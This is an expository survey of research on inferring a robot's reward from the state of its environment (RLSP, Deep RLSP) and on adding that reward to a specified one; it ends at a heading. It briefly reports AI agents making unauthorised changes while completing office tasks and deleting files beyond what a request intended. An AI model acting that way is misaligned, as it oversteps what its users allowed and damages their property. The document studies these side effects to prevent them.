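# Combining a Reward Inferred from the State of the Environment with Other Evidence of Human Preferences

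## Background: what a room tells a robot, and what it leaves out

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each state the world can be in. It is hard to write a rule that covers everything people care about, so researchers have tried to let robots learn it from people's behaviour, such as what they ask for, how they do a task themselves, and when they push the robot away. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) added another source of evidence, the state in which a robot finds the place where it will work. People have already arranged that place to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they want, and using it requires no extra effort from them. The reward function that a robot infers from this evidence is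 called the state-inferred reward. It tends to favour leaving everything as it is, so it needs to be combined with other evidence.

### The vase in the way

The standard example is a small room with a vase in the middle and a purple door. Alice tells her robot to go to the purple door and doesn't mention the vase. A reward function based on her request rewards the robot only for being at the door, and the shortest path runs through the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post on the same work, point out that the robot's model of the room may predict perfectly that the vase will break, but its reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken.

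But the vase is still intact, even though Alice has been walking around that room for a long time. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, because avoiding it takes a little effort. The remaining explanation is that she wants it intact, so the robot should avoid it too.

A robot can infer what people want from signs of their effort. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, because apples don't get into baskets by themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the examples of shoes lined up at an entrance and a spotless carpet beside a paved path, where people must have deliberately avoided stepping on the carpet. A dusty vase is little evidence that Alice likes dust, because dust settles whatever she wants. The robot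 therefore has to separate what the user could not control from what the user deliberately arranged, as Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*. This requires knowing how the world works. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice had collected it on purpose.

The vase example predates this line of work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. They wrote that one can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, used the same example and added scratching furniture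 and bumping into people. Amodei and colleagues also remarked in passing that the existing state of a place may reflect human preferences, an observation that Shah and colleagues later turned into a method.

Current robots still break the vase, or its equivalent. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator add-on that tracks damage to every object in a household scene. They used it to test GR00T, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and language instructions into robot movements. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of trials, but did so without damage in only 4%. For a single cabinet-style door, the figures were 92% and 32%. Any damage, even a scuff, spoils a trial under this measure, and the simulator only approximates real breakage. A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. When the researchers trained a robot from scratch to place a plate,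 it almost never completed the task safely with task reward alone, but did so over 80% of the time when the reward included a penalty for damage. So the robot could learn to be careful when damage was penalized. But people had to set how much force, heat or water each object could withstand, which is the kind of list-making that worried Amodei and colleagues.

### Why nobody mentions the vase

Shah and Krasheninnikov say people forget preferences of this sort because they are used to having them satisfied and because there are so many of them. Their example is a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and has an incentive to be quick. It might track dirt and oil over clean furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or keep trying to serve during a power cut. Few people writing instructions for a waiter would think to mention wine bottles, since human waiters don't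 need to be told. The robot might also split one dish into several to earn more points, but that is a different failure, and a preference for keeping the room as it was would not prevent it.

Linguists explain this habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) use the maxim to explain what is missing from the image captions used to train vision-language models. The phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because the second is too obvious to write down. Similarly, people don't caption a picture of a cat and a dog by saying that it contains no parrots. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection, actually use negation. They also found that annotators will supply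 such information when the instructions ask for it, so people know these things but don't volunteer them.

This evidence comes from captions, and a caption writer lacks the listener and purpose that someone instructing a robot has. Still, the maxim applies at least as naturally to instructions, since "Go to the purple door, and don't break anything on the way" would be slightly insulting to a person.

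Software agents also receive requests that leave conditions unstated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios built around such requests. One is "Delete old documents to free up space", which doesn't mention sparing active projects or files that have no backup. The best of the 16 models they ran met every condition in 48.3% of scenarios. They had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, so the results overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in office tasks chosen differently, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made unauthorised changes, or 4.1% when the request was unambiguous.

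### The basic concepts

The literature describes all this with a small stock of terms, and the vase room is enough to introduce them.

A state, $s$, is a full description of the environment at one moment: where the robot stands, where the vase is, whether it is whole. The state in which the robot starts work is $s_0$. An action, $a$, is something the robot or the person can do in a state, such as taking a step or standing still. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change states:

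$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

which reads as the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a step onto the vase always breaks it, that probability is 1 for the state with the broken vase. A policy is a way of behaving, written as the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on the carpet. The reward is a weighted sum of features:

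$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

where each $f$ is a feature and each $\theta$ its weight. Alice's request gives the purple door a weight of, say, 1 and everything else a weight of 0. This is the specified reward, the one a person explicitly hands over. The true reward, which would capture what Alice wants in full and which the robot never observes, has a negative weight on broken vases as well. In this notation an omission and an indifference look exactly alike, since both are zeros. Amodei and colleagues make the same point when they say that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest.

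Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual problem backwards. Instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward, it looks for the weights that best explain behaviour already observed:

$$\text{find } \theta \text{ for which } p(\tau \mid \theta) \text{ is high}$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of a person's states and actions. In the vase room, the robot has only the last state of Alice's trajectory, and Shah and colleagues have it simulate the pasts that could have led to that state.

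To link behaviour to reward one needs some assumption about how well people pursue what they want. The usual one is that they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an option $c$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(c \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } c)$$

The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, sets how reliably a person's choices follow reward. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit of reward. With $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, with $\beta = 1$ they take the better option about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ they take it about 99% of the time. Under this model, people make mistakes mostly when doing so loses them little reward.

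The last three terms come from Bayesian statistics. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is what the robot believes about the weights before it looks around. The likelihood, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, is how probable the observed state would be if Alice had those weights. The posterior is the belief after looking:

$$p(\theta \mid s_0) \propto p(s_0 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice wants the vase whole, doesn't care, or wants it broken, and that the chance of finding it intact after all this time is 95%, 30% and 1% in the three cases. The posterior probability that she wants it whole is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.01), or about 75%. Now suppose the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, so that it would have a 90% chance of being intact even if Alice didn't care. The probability that she wants it whole falls to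 about 51%, with nearly all the remainder on her not caring, because the vase would probably have survived in either case.

### Other evidence of what people want

The state of the room is one source among several. Jeon and colleagues survey the others:

- A specified reward is a formula that an engineer writes, and a robot can treat it as evidence about the true reward, reliable mainly in the environments the engineer had in mind.
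- An instruction, such as "avoid the rug", picks out the courses of behaviour that are consistent with the words.
- In a demonstration the person does the task, and the robot assumes that this way of doing it was better than most of the alternatives.
- In a comparison the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one.
- A correction is a physical push on the robot during a movement, and it shows which way the movement should have gone.
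- Switching the robot off shows that the person would rather have it stop than carry on with what it was about to do.

People give some evidence of their preferences on purpose and, as Jeon and colleagues put it, leak the rest. Someone who lunges for the off switch is trying to prevent an accident, and only incidentally gives the robot information about the reward. The state of a room is the clearest case of leaked evidence, because Alice may have arranged her room years before anyone thought of buying a robot.

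### Status quo bias

Another way to make a robot leave things alone is to penalise change directly, without inferring a reward. The crudest version penalises any distance from the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would also resist changes that other people make or that happen naturally. Subtler penalties compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that these still penalise effects that people want. A robot sent for coffee might buy a cup somewhere rather than disturb the water and the coffee maker. Inferring a reward is meant to be more selective, protecting the things people put effort into while leaving the rest open to change.

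In practice, the inferred reward also strongly favours inaction. The robot infers the reward by assuming that Alice was pursuing it and ended up at $s_0$, so $s_0$ is very likely to come out as the best state. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that starts in $s_0$ and can do nothing will then usually do nothing. Shah's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this the "status quo bias". There are exceptions, such as the apples example, where the inferred reward can lead the robot to pick more.

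Standing still is often sensible for a robot, because if people have already arranged a place to their liking, most changes will make it worse. But people buy household robots to do chores, which are changes that somebody wants. Lindner and colleagues imagine Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean Bob would like the room to be. Worse, a model that assumes Bob acts on his preferences will tend to treat the mess as a sign that he doesn't much mind it.

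Neither reward is enough alone. A robot that optimises only the specified reward reaches the purple door but breaks the vase, while one that optimises only the state-inferred reward spares the vase but usually doesn't head for the door at all. The two rewards complement each other fairly well. Shah's analysis finds that the state is particularly informative about what should not change, and people are likely to forget to state those preferences. They do remember to state the change they want, which often can't be inferred from the room. The simplest remedy is to add the two rewards with a weight on one of them, but they will conflict wherever the task disturbs something the state-inferred reward protects, and nothing in the sum indicates whether Alice would mind the disturbance.

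Shah's dissertation states the problem more broadly. A person has been acting in an environment for some time, and a robot that sees only the final state must infer as much as it can about the person's reward. To get the robot to change anything, its designers will usually have to "integrate the inferred reward with other sources of preference information". Shah combines them in a model where the robot must maximise a reward that only the person knows. The robot uses what it learns from the room as its prior, which it can revise based on what the person later says or does.

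## Inferring a reward from a single observed state

Shah and colleagues infer a reward from the state of a room with an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It takes a single state, $s_0$, and returns a weight for each feature. The algorithm considers every sequence of events that could have ended in $s_0$, computes how probable each would be for a person with given weights, and adjusts the weights until $s_0$ is as probable as possible.

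### The model of Alice

RLSP assumes that Alice acted for $T$ time steps before the robot arrived, starting in a state $s_{-T}$ and ending in $s_0$, and that she was Boltzmann-rational at every step. An action can matter later as well as now, so the algorithm first computes how good each action was in the long run:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

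$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$: the reward in $s$ plus the value of wherever the action leads. $V_t(s)$ is the value of the state itself, and it comes close to the best $Q$ when one action is much better than the rest. The calculation begins at time 0, after which there is nothing left to gain, and runs backwards to $-T$. Alice's policy follows from it:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \exp(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))$$

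This is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ set to 1. Fixing $\beta$ loses no generality, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. However, the size of the inferred weights then depends on how noisy Alice's choices are, so a weight of 2 in the state-inferred reward doesn't necessarily represent a preference twice as strong as a weight of 1 in the specified reward.

### Adding up the pasts

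If the robot had watched Alice, it would know her whole trajectory $\tau$, whose probability is a product of her choices and their outcomes:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Since the robot saw only the last state, RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

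Suppose that each time Alice crosses a room, she can walk straight, which saves time but breaks a vase, or go round, which gives her a reward of 0. The time saved gives her a reward of 1. If she is indifferent to the vase, she goes round with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^1) = 0.269$. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by 3, walking straight gives her $1 - 3 = -2$, and she goes round with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^{-2}) = 0.881$. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to Alice caring about the vase and being indifferent to it. If she has crossed once and the vase is intact, the probability that she cares is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269), or 0.77.

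A broken vase stays broken, so the vase is intact after three passages only if Alice walked around it every time. The probability of that is about 0.68 if she cares about the vase and 0.019 if she doesn't, so an intact vase raises the robot's belief that she cares to 0.97. An intact vase is therefore stronger evidence the longer people have been walking past it. A broken vase lowers the probability that Alice cares to 0.14 after one passage but only to 0.24 after three, because a careful person has had more chances to break it by accident.

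Now suppose a carpet covers the full width of the room, so that Alice has to cross it. The robot finds the same room whether she likes carpets, dislikes them or has no opinion. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and the robot's belief about carpets doesn't change, however many times she crosses. Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as a choice that people have made. The spotless carpet they describe is different because people could take another route.

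### The gradient over pasts

Two candidate rewards are easy to compare. With continuous weights on several features there are too many candidates, so RLSP starts from some $\theta$, finds the direction in which $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. The direction is a weighted average over pasts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

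Each past counts in proportion to its probability given $s_0$ and the current weights, and pasts that could not have led to $s_0$ drop out. In a world without chance, the gradient for one past is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$ is the feature expectations, the average total of each feature that a person with the current weights would accumulate from the same start. The gradient is therefore the actual feature totals minus those expected under the current weights. When outcomes are partly random, Shah and colleagues add a term that corrects for chance, because Alice chose her actions before she knew how they would turn out, and a chance outcome shouldn't count as something she wanted.

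For one trip through the vase room, a model with a weight of zero on broken vases predicts 0.731 broken vases on average, while the past consistent with the observed room contains none. The gradient is the difference, −0.731, so the weight falls. At a weight of −3, the prediction is 0.119 and the gradient is still slightly negative. The gradient never reaches zero, because a larger penalty always makes an intact vase more likely. With nothing to limit it, the penalty would therefore grow forever.

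Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior that pulls every weight towards zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the penalty in this example is about 0.6 after one passage and 1.3 after three. A robot that gains a reward of 1 by walking straight would still break the vase when the penalty is 0.6, although it has correctly inferred that Alice would mind.

Listing the pasts one by one is hopeless. A person with five possible actions has about 95 trillion action sequences of length 20. RLSP avoids the list with a dynamic programme, a calculation that stores intermediate results for each state and reuses them:

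1. A backward sweep from time 0 to $-T$ computes $Q$, $V$ and the feature expectations $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ for every state.
2. A forward sweep from $-T$ to 0 computes $p(s_t)$, the probability of being in each state at each time.
3. During the forward sweep the algorithm also keeps, for each state, a running total $G_t(s_t)$ of the gradient contributions of all the paths that reach it, weighted by their probability.

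The running total obeys

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\big[\,p(s_t{=}s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\,\big]$$

where $g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')] - \mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the contribution of a single step. It starts at zero, and the gradient is $G_0(s_0)/p(s_0)$. The work now grows in proportion to $T$ instead of exponentially, but it needs an entry for every state, which restricts RLSP to small grids.

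The result is a single best set of weights, with no indication of how confident the robot should be in each. A weight of zero can mean that Alice doesn't care about the feature or that the room contained no evidence about it. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that distinguishes these cases by sampling from the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier in early tests, and they didn't develop it further. They suggest that it could be used to plan cautiously or to find features the robot should ask Alice about.

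### What the robot has to know beforehand

One state can carry this much information only because the robot already knows a great deal, including the dynamics, which it needs to work out what must have happened. An intact vase is evidence that Alice avoided breaking it because vases don't mend themselves. If they did, she could have broken it many times and it would still be intact now. Without dynamics, the robot could still look for regularities and preserve those, but it would preserve the wrong things as readily as the right ones. For example, most cliffs have no warning sign, so such a robot might stop people from putting one up.

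Inferring a reward from a single state requires features. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the reward could be any function of the state, the result would probably be a degenerate reward that assigns 1 to $s_0$ and 0 to every other state. That reward fits the observation but gives no useful information about a room with the chair moved. A short list of features, such as broken vases and apples in baskets, rules it out because any weight that favours this room also applies to other rooms. Whoever writes the list therefore decides in advance which things Alice might care about.

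Shah and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. The dynamics seem the smaller worry, since they are facts about the world that a capable robot needs to know anyway. It is less clear whether the right features are also facts about the world or depend on what people happen to value.

### Where Alice started and how long she had

The robot wasn't there when Alice began, so it has to assume both $s_{-T}$ and $T$. Shah and colleagues compared two versions of RLSP, one given the true starting state and one given a uniform prior, which treats every starting state as equally likely.

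In the vase room, knowing the starting state made the inferred reward somewhat less accurate. Few paths led from that state to the observed one, and most of them crossed a carpet, so RLSP wrongly gave carpets a small positive weight. With a uniform prior over starting states, this weight fell to nearly zero. The penalty on broken vases also shrank, because from many starting states Alice would never have come near the vase. The weight on apples in the basket fell somewhat too, because one or two apples might have been there already, in which case Alice had picked fewer.

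A second room had its vase far from any sensible route between Alice's start and her goal. With the start known, RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase. With the uniform prior, RLSP also included pasts in which Alice had started at the purple door and would have had to avoid the vase. It therefore inferred a penalty for broken vases, and the robot left the vase intact, although the penalty depended on pasts that never happened. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is quite robust to the uniform prior, at least in grids this small.

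The assumed duration $T$ matters more. In the constructed example, a robot that assumes three passages when there was only one will be 97% sure that Alice cares, when it should be 77% sure. When Shah and colleagues set $T$ too low, the robot learned little, since one or two actions could serve almost any goal. When they set it too high, the robot still learned what to avoid but misjudged what to do, because picking only two apples in 100 time steps suggests that a person doesn't want apples very much.

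The oddest result came from a toy train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot found the train running and one battery gone. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would explain.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, describe RLSP as "highly sensitive" to $T$, while Shah and colleagues found that performance declined gracefully towards that of the specified reward alone. Which description fits the results depends on whether the robot is learning tasks or prohibitions. A designer who wants only prohibitions from the room, and will get the tasks from instructions, can err towards a high $T$, though the penalties will then be stronger than the evidence warrants.

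### Deep RLSP

Lindner and colleagues published Deep RLSP in 2021 to extend the method beyond gridworlds. It samples some likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. Simulators run forwards, and a forward simulation from a guessed start will almost never arrive at exactly $s_0$, so the researchers trained two neural networks to simulate backwards. An inverse policy predicts which action led to the present state, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the state in which the person took that action. Alternating between them produces a past one step at a time.

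To compute the gradient, the algorithm simulates backwards from $s_0$ and totals the features along the way. It then simulates forwards from the start of that simulated past, using the current reward, and subtracts the second total from the first. Suppose the vase is intact in $s_0$ but the current reward favours breaking it. The backward simulation contains an intact vase because it starts from $s_0$, while the forward simulation breaks the vase. The difference raises the reward for intact vases, and learning stops when the two totals match.

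A third network, a variational autoencoder, replaced the handwritten features. It learns to encode each state as a list of 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state, and those numbers served as the features. Its training data came mostly from a robot moving at random, so nobody had to label anything. By comparison, Lindner and colleagues note that using human feedback to teach the same simulated robot to run had taken 750 comparisons between video clips.

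They tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states from the expert's behaviour. They mainly compared it with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL also received the expert's action and the next state. They also tested two simplified versions that ignored the past. AverageFeatures rewards resemblance to the average of the observed states, and Waypoints rewards closeness to any one of them. The table gives average scores over three runs.

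| Task | Expert | States given | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1 | 303 | 6 | – | 1,000 |
| | | 10 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 1 | 4,591 | 6,466 | – | −288 |
| | | 10 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −10 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 1 | 5,730 | 12,443 | – | −335 |
| | | 10 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −80 | −283 |
| Hopper, penalised for falling | 3,363 | 1 | 1,850 | 2,537 | – | 990 |
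| | | 10 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |

Deep RLSP beat GAIL in every case here except the pendulum. Its standard error there was 299, about what one success in three runs would produce. The hopper result depends on the scoring rule. When episodes end at the first fall, as is usual, Deep RLSP scored 68 from one state and GAIL scored 991, because Deep RLSP's hopper jumped and fell over while GAIL's stood still.

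The comparison with AverageFeatures is less favorable to Deep RLSP. AverageFeatures ignores the past, yet it reached 93% of the expert's score at running backwards when given a single state, while Deep RLSP reached 43%. A state in MuJoCo includes the speed of every joint, so a single state of a running cheetah already contains most of the information that defines running. These tasks therefore give little reason to simulate the past.

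Better evidence comes from two skills that are hard to write as a reward, balancing on the front leg and jumping in big leaps. Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop forward from one balancing state, with some falls, and neither simplified version produced anything similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the jumping closely, perhaps because a single mid-air state doesn't show what kind of jump the cheetah is making. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, after a numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive. With handwritten features, Deep RLSP also reproduced RLSP's behaviour on the original grids, where AverageFeatures failed several tests.

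Some limitations of the Deep RLSP experiments matter for combining the inferred reward with other evidence. The skill experiments evaluated the policy that Deep RLSP trained while inferring the reward. When a new policy was trained to optimise the learned reward fully, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. A designer who wants to combine evidence from the room with a specified reward needs the inferred reward itself, and the robot will optimise the total as hard as it can. The simulated human and robot also shared a body, so the robot could copy the inferred policy directly, which a robot in Alice's house can't do.

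Lindner and colleagues also simulated only ten steps backward, because by 30 steps the errors of the inverse models had built up and results were worse. By comparison, people arrange a living room over months. Deep RLSP is less sensitive than RLSP to the assumed duration, because its inverse models learn from varied data that isn't tied to a particular starting state. But training them this way also discards the robot's information about the starting state. Lindner and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then settle on a past in which the person began in $s_0$ and did nothing, though they didn't see this happen. They also still needed a simulator, because rewards and policies obtained with a learned forward model failed in the actual environment.

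### How people read traces

People make this kind of inference from very little evidence. Lindner and colleagues give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors have never been in that situation, but they immediately take care because the house obviously took somebody a lot of effort. Psychologists have tested whether people make such inferences by reconstructing the past. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants pictures of small rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door a person had entered through and which corner the person was heading for.

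The researchers compared people's answers with the predictions of a model that has the same structure as RLSP. For each possible path, the model multiplies the probability that someone with a given door and goal would take it by the probability that it would leave crumbs in that spot, then adds up the results. Its predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.94, including in rooms where people were unsure. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, had a correlation of 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers.

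In a second experiment, 40 other participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. Their drawings looked much like the model's reconstructions, though with more detours, and the doors and corners in the drawings predicted the first group's judgements with a correlation of 0.89. A third experiment used two piles of crumbs and asked whether one person or two had been in the room. People still agreed with the model, but less closely, with a correlation of 0.76. They had the most trouble when they had to weigh one person's path against two people's.

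These experiments support the general form of the inference more than its use for inferring a reward. Participants knew from the instructions that someone had been there and had walked directly to one goal, so they didn't have to work out whether the person had a purpose. Their task was also to infer where the person was going, while the vase problem is about what a person took care to avoid on the way.

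The ability seems to begin early. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger report in *What happened here?* that children combine physical reasoning with such traces to infer what someone did. Children understand, for instance, that lifting an upside-down cup of rice will leave grains behind, while lifting a cup with a few large rocks in it need not. Psychology has nevertheless concentrated on what people infer from others' appearance and behaviour, according to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's *Traces of Our Past* (2024), a review of how people find social meaning in the physical world. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators but fail to infer from a python's track that there is a python in the bush. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that knowing about objects and about other minds may not be enough unless an animal can also connect the two. RLSP connects them by multiplying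 Alice's policy by the dynamics.

This psychological work led to the closest successor of RLSP. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had found paths by trial and error. An earlier version of their method used over 300,000 simulated trajectories per goal, most of which never passed through the right square. Chandra and colleagues needed only ten samples per goal because they started from the observed state and traced paths backwards, as graphics programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp. Their method handles pasts of any length, so it doesn't have to assume a duration, and the snapshot can come from the middle of someone's activity. In one test, the task was to infer which word a person had been spelling from the lettered blocks they abandoned at a fire alarm. The method's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 participants. But the method returns only a probability for each of a list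 of goals, with a reward only for reaching the goal, so it can't infer whether the person cared about vases along the way.

No later method seems to infer a full reward from one state. Research has moved to related problems with more evidence. *MARPLE* (2024) tests the ability to work out who did something in a household, such as turning on an appliance, from visual, audio and language evidence. Both Monte Carlo simulation and a language model did worse than people. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) presents a system that infers a preference from a user's earlier actions, puts it into words, such as "wash fruit before eating", and plans with it. Past behaviour is richer evidence than a single state, but it has to be recorded. The paper's benchmark covers 290 preferences.

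### Errors that carry over

Errors in the state-inferred reward carry over to the combined reward. Many of them come from misspecification, meaning that the model linking Alice's room to her wishes contains a false assumption. More evidence doesn't correct these errors and can make them worse. For example, if a robot's model leaves out the fact that dust settles, the robot will be more confident that Alice likes dust after seeing ten dusty vases than after seeing one.

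RLSP also falsely assumes that Alice has finished everything she meant to do by $s_0$, when the robot arrives. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds the living room full of boxes and may infer that she wants them there. She packed them for the move, but the model includes no time after $s_0$ when packing could lead to reward. Allowing for unfinished activity, as Chandra and colleagues do, would help, provided that moving house is among the goals the robot considers.

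Bob is too busy to tidy his room, and a robot that doesn't know what else he could be doing can misread the mess. In an example with invented numbers, Bob is equally likely to value a tidy room at 3 or not to care. If the robot thinks he could only tidy or do nothing, it expects him to leave a mess 5% of the time if he cares and 50% of the time if he doesn't. After finding a mess, it puts the probability that he cares at 9%. If the robot instead compares only tidying and spending the evening on work worth 5 to Bob, it expects him to leave the mess 88% of the time if he cares and 99% of the time if he doesn't. The probability that he cares is then 47%, barely below the initial 50%. The mess is almost no evidence about whether Bob cares, but the robot can only know that if it knows about the work.

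Most homes also have several residents. Lindner and colleagues observe that the state then results from everyone's combined efforts, with each person limited by what the others do, but their model assumes a single person. If one flatmate opens the window every morning and the other shuts it every evening, a robot that arrives at night will infer that "the user" likes it shut. The robot may also misjudge how many people are involved. Participants in the crumb experiments found this hard to judge even with only two possibilities.

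Finally, RLSP would infer no preference for conditions that people depend on but did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues use the example of oxygen in the air. They consider this a minor matter for household robots that could become important for more capable systems. RLSP would also infer no preference about things that Alice had no opportunity to disturb, like the vase far from her route. When sources are combined, a missing preference of this kind is easier to correct than a false one. One instruction can supply it, whereas a reward for dust will keep conflicting with the instruction to clean.

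## Adding the two rewards, or using one as the prior for the other

The simplest way to make a robot act on both rewards is to add them. Shah and colleagues give the robot

$$r_{\text{final}}(s) = r_{\text{inferred}}(s) + \lambda\, r_{\text{specified}}(s)$$

where $r_{\text{inferred}}$ is the state-inferred reward and the combination weight, $\lambda$, sets how much the specified reward counts against it. With $\lambda$ at 0 the robot ignores what Alice asked for, and with a very large $\lambda$ it ignores what it learned from her room. Both rewards are weighted sums of features, so adding them means adding their weights. If RLSP inferred a weight of −3 on broken vases and Alice's request puts a weight of 1 on the purple door, then $\lambda = 2$ produces a robot that values the door at 2 and a broken vase at −3.

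Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a "simple heuristic", which they used to demonstrate the algorithm. Ideally, they write, the robot would notice where the two rewards conflict and ask Alice how to proceed. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) note in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that many researchers who combine rewards simply add them, and they connect this practice to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of several utility functions leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome scores higher on one function without scoring lower on another. This holds only if the functions are correct, and a specified reward that omits the vase is incorrect.

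### Choosing λ

Suppose the robot can take the direct path through the vase, take a detour, or stay where it is. The table gives invented totals for each option.

| Option | State-inferred total | Specified total | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −4 | 10 | −4 + 10λ |
| Detour | −1 | 8 | −1 + 8λ |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour beats staying put when −1 + 8λ > 0, which means λ > 0.125. It beats the direct path when −1 + 8λ > −4 + 10λ, which means λ < 1.5. If λ is below 0.125, the robot doesn't move, and if λ is above 1.5, it takes the direct path and breaks the vase. All three options are Pareto-optimal, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help to choose among them.

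Doubling every weight in the state-inferred reward doesn't change how it ranks the three options, but it moves the window for λ to between 0.25 and 3. With λ = 2, the robot breaks the vase under the original weights and leaves it intact under the doubled weights. With λ = 0.2, it takes the detour under the original weights and stays put under the doubled weights. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only once the scales of both rewards are fixed.

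Neither scale is fixed in practice. The size of the inferred weights depends on how noisily Alice chose, how long the robot thinks she has been there, and the prior. The size of the specified weights depends on whether an engineer happened to write 1 or 100. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this mismatch in a small simulated kitchen that already contained a cake. RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes, while their hand-specified reward gave cakes a weight of 1. Both rewards favoured baking another cake, so the mismatch did no harm. But if the specified reward had given the weight of 1 to toast instead, a plain sum with λ = 1 would have favoured toast by ten to one, and the robot could have learned very little from that ratio about how much Alice likes cake.

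Sometimes no value of λ makes the weighted sum favor the detour. Suppose the detour's inferred total were −3.5 instead of −1, perhaps because RLSP had attached small penalties to several harmless things along the way. The robot would then stay put for any λ below 0.4 and break the vase for any λ above it, even though the detour may still be what Alice would choose.

### The gridworld tests

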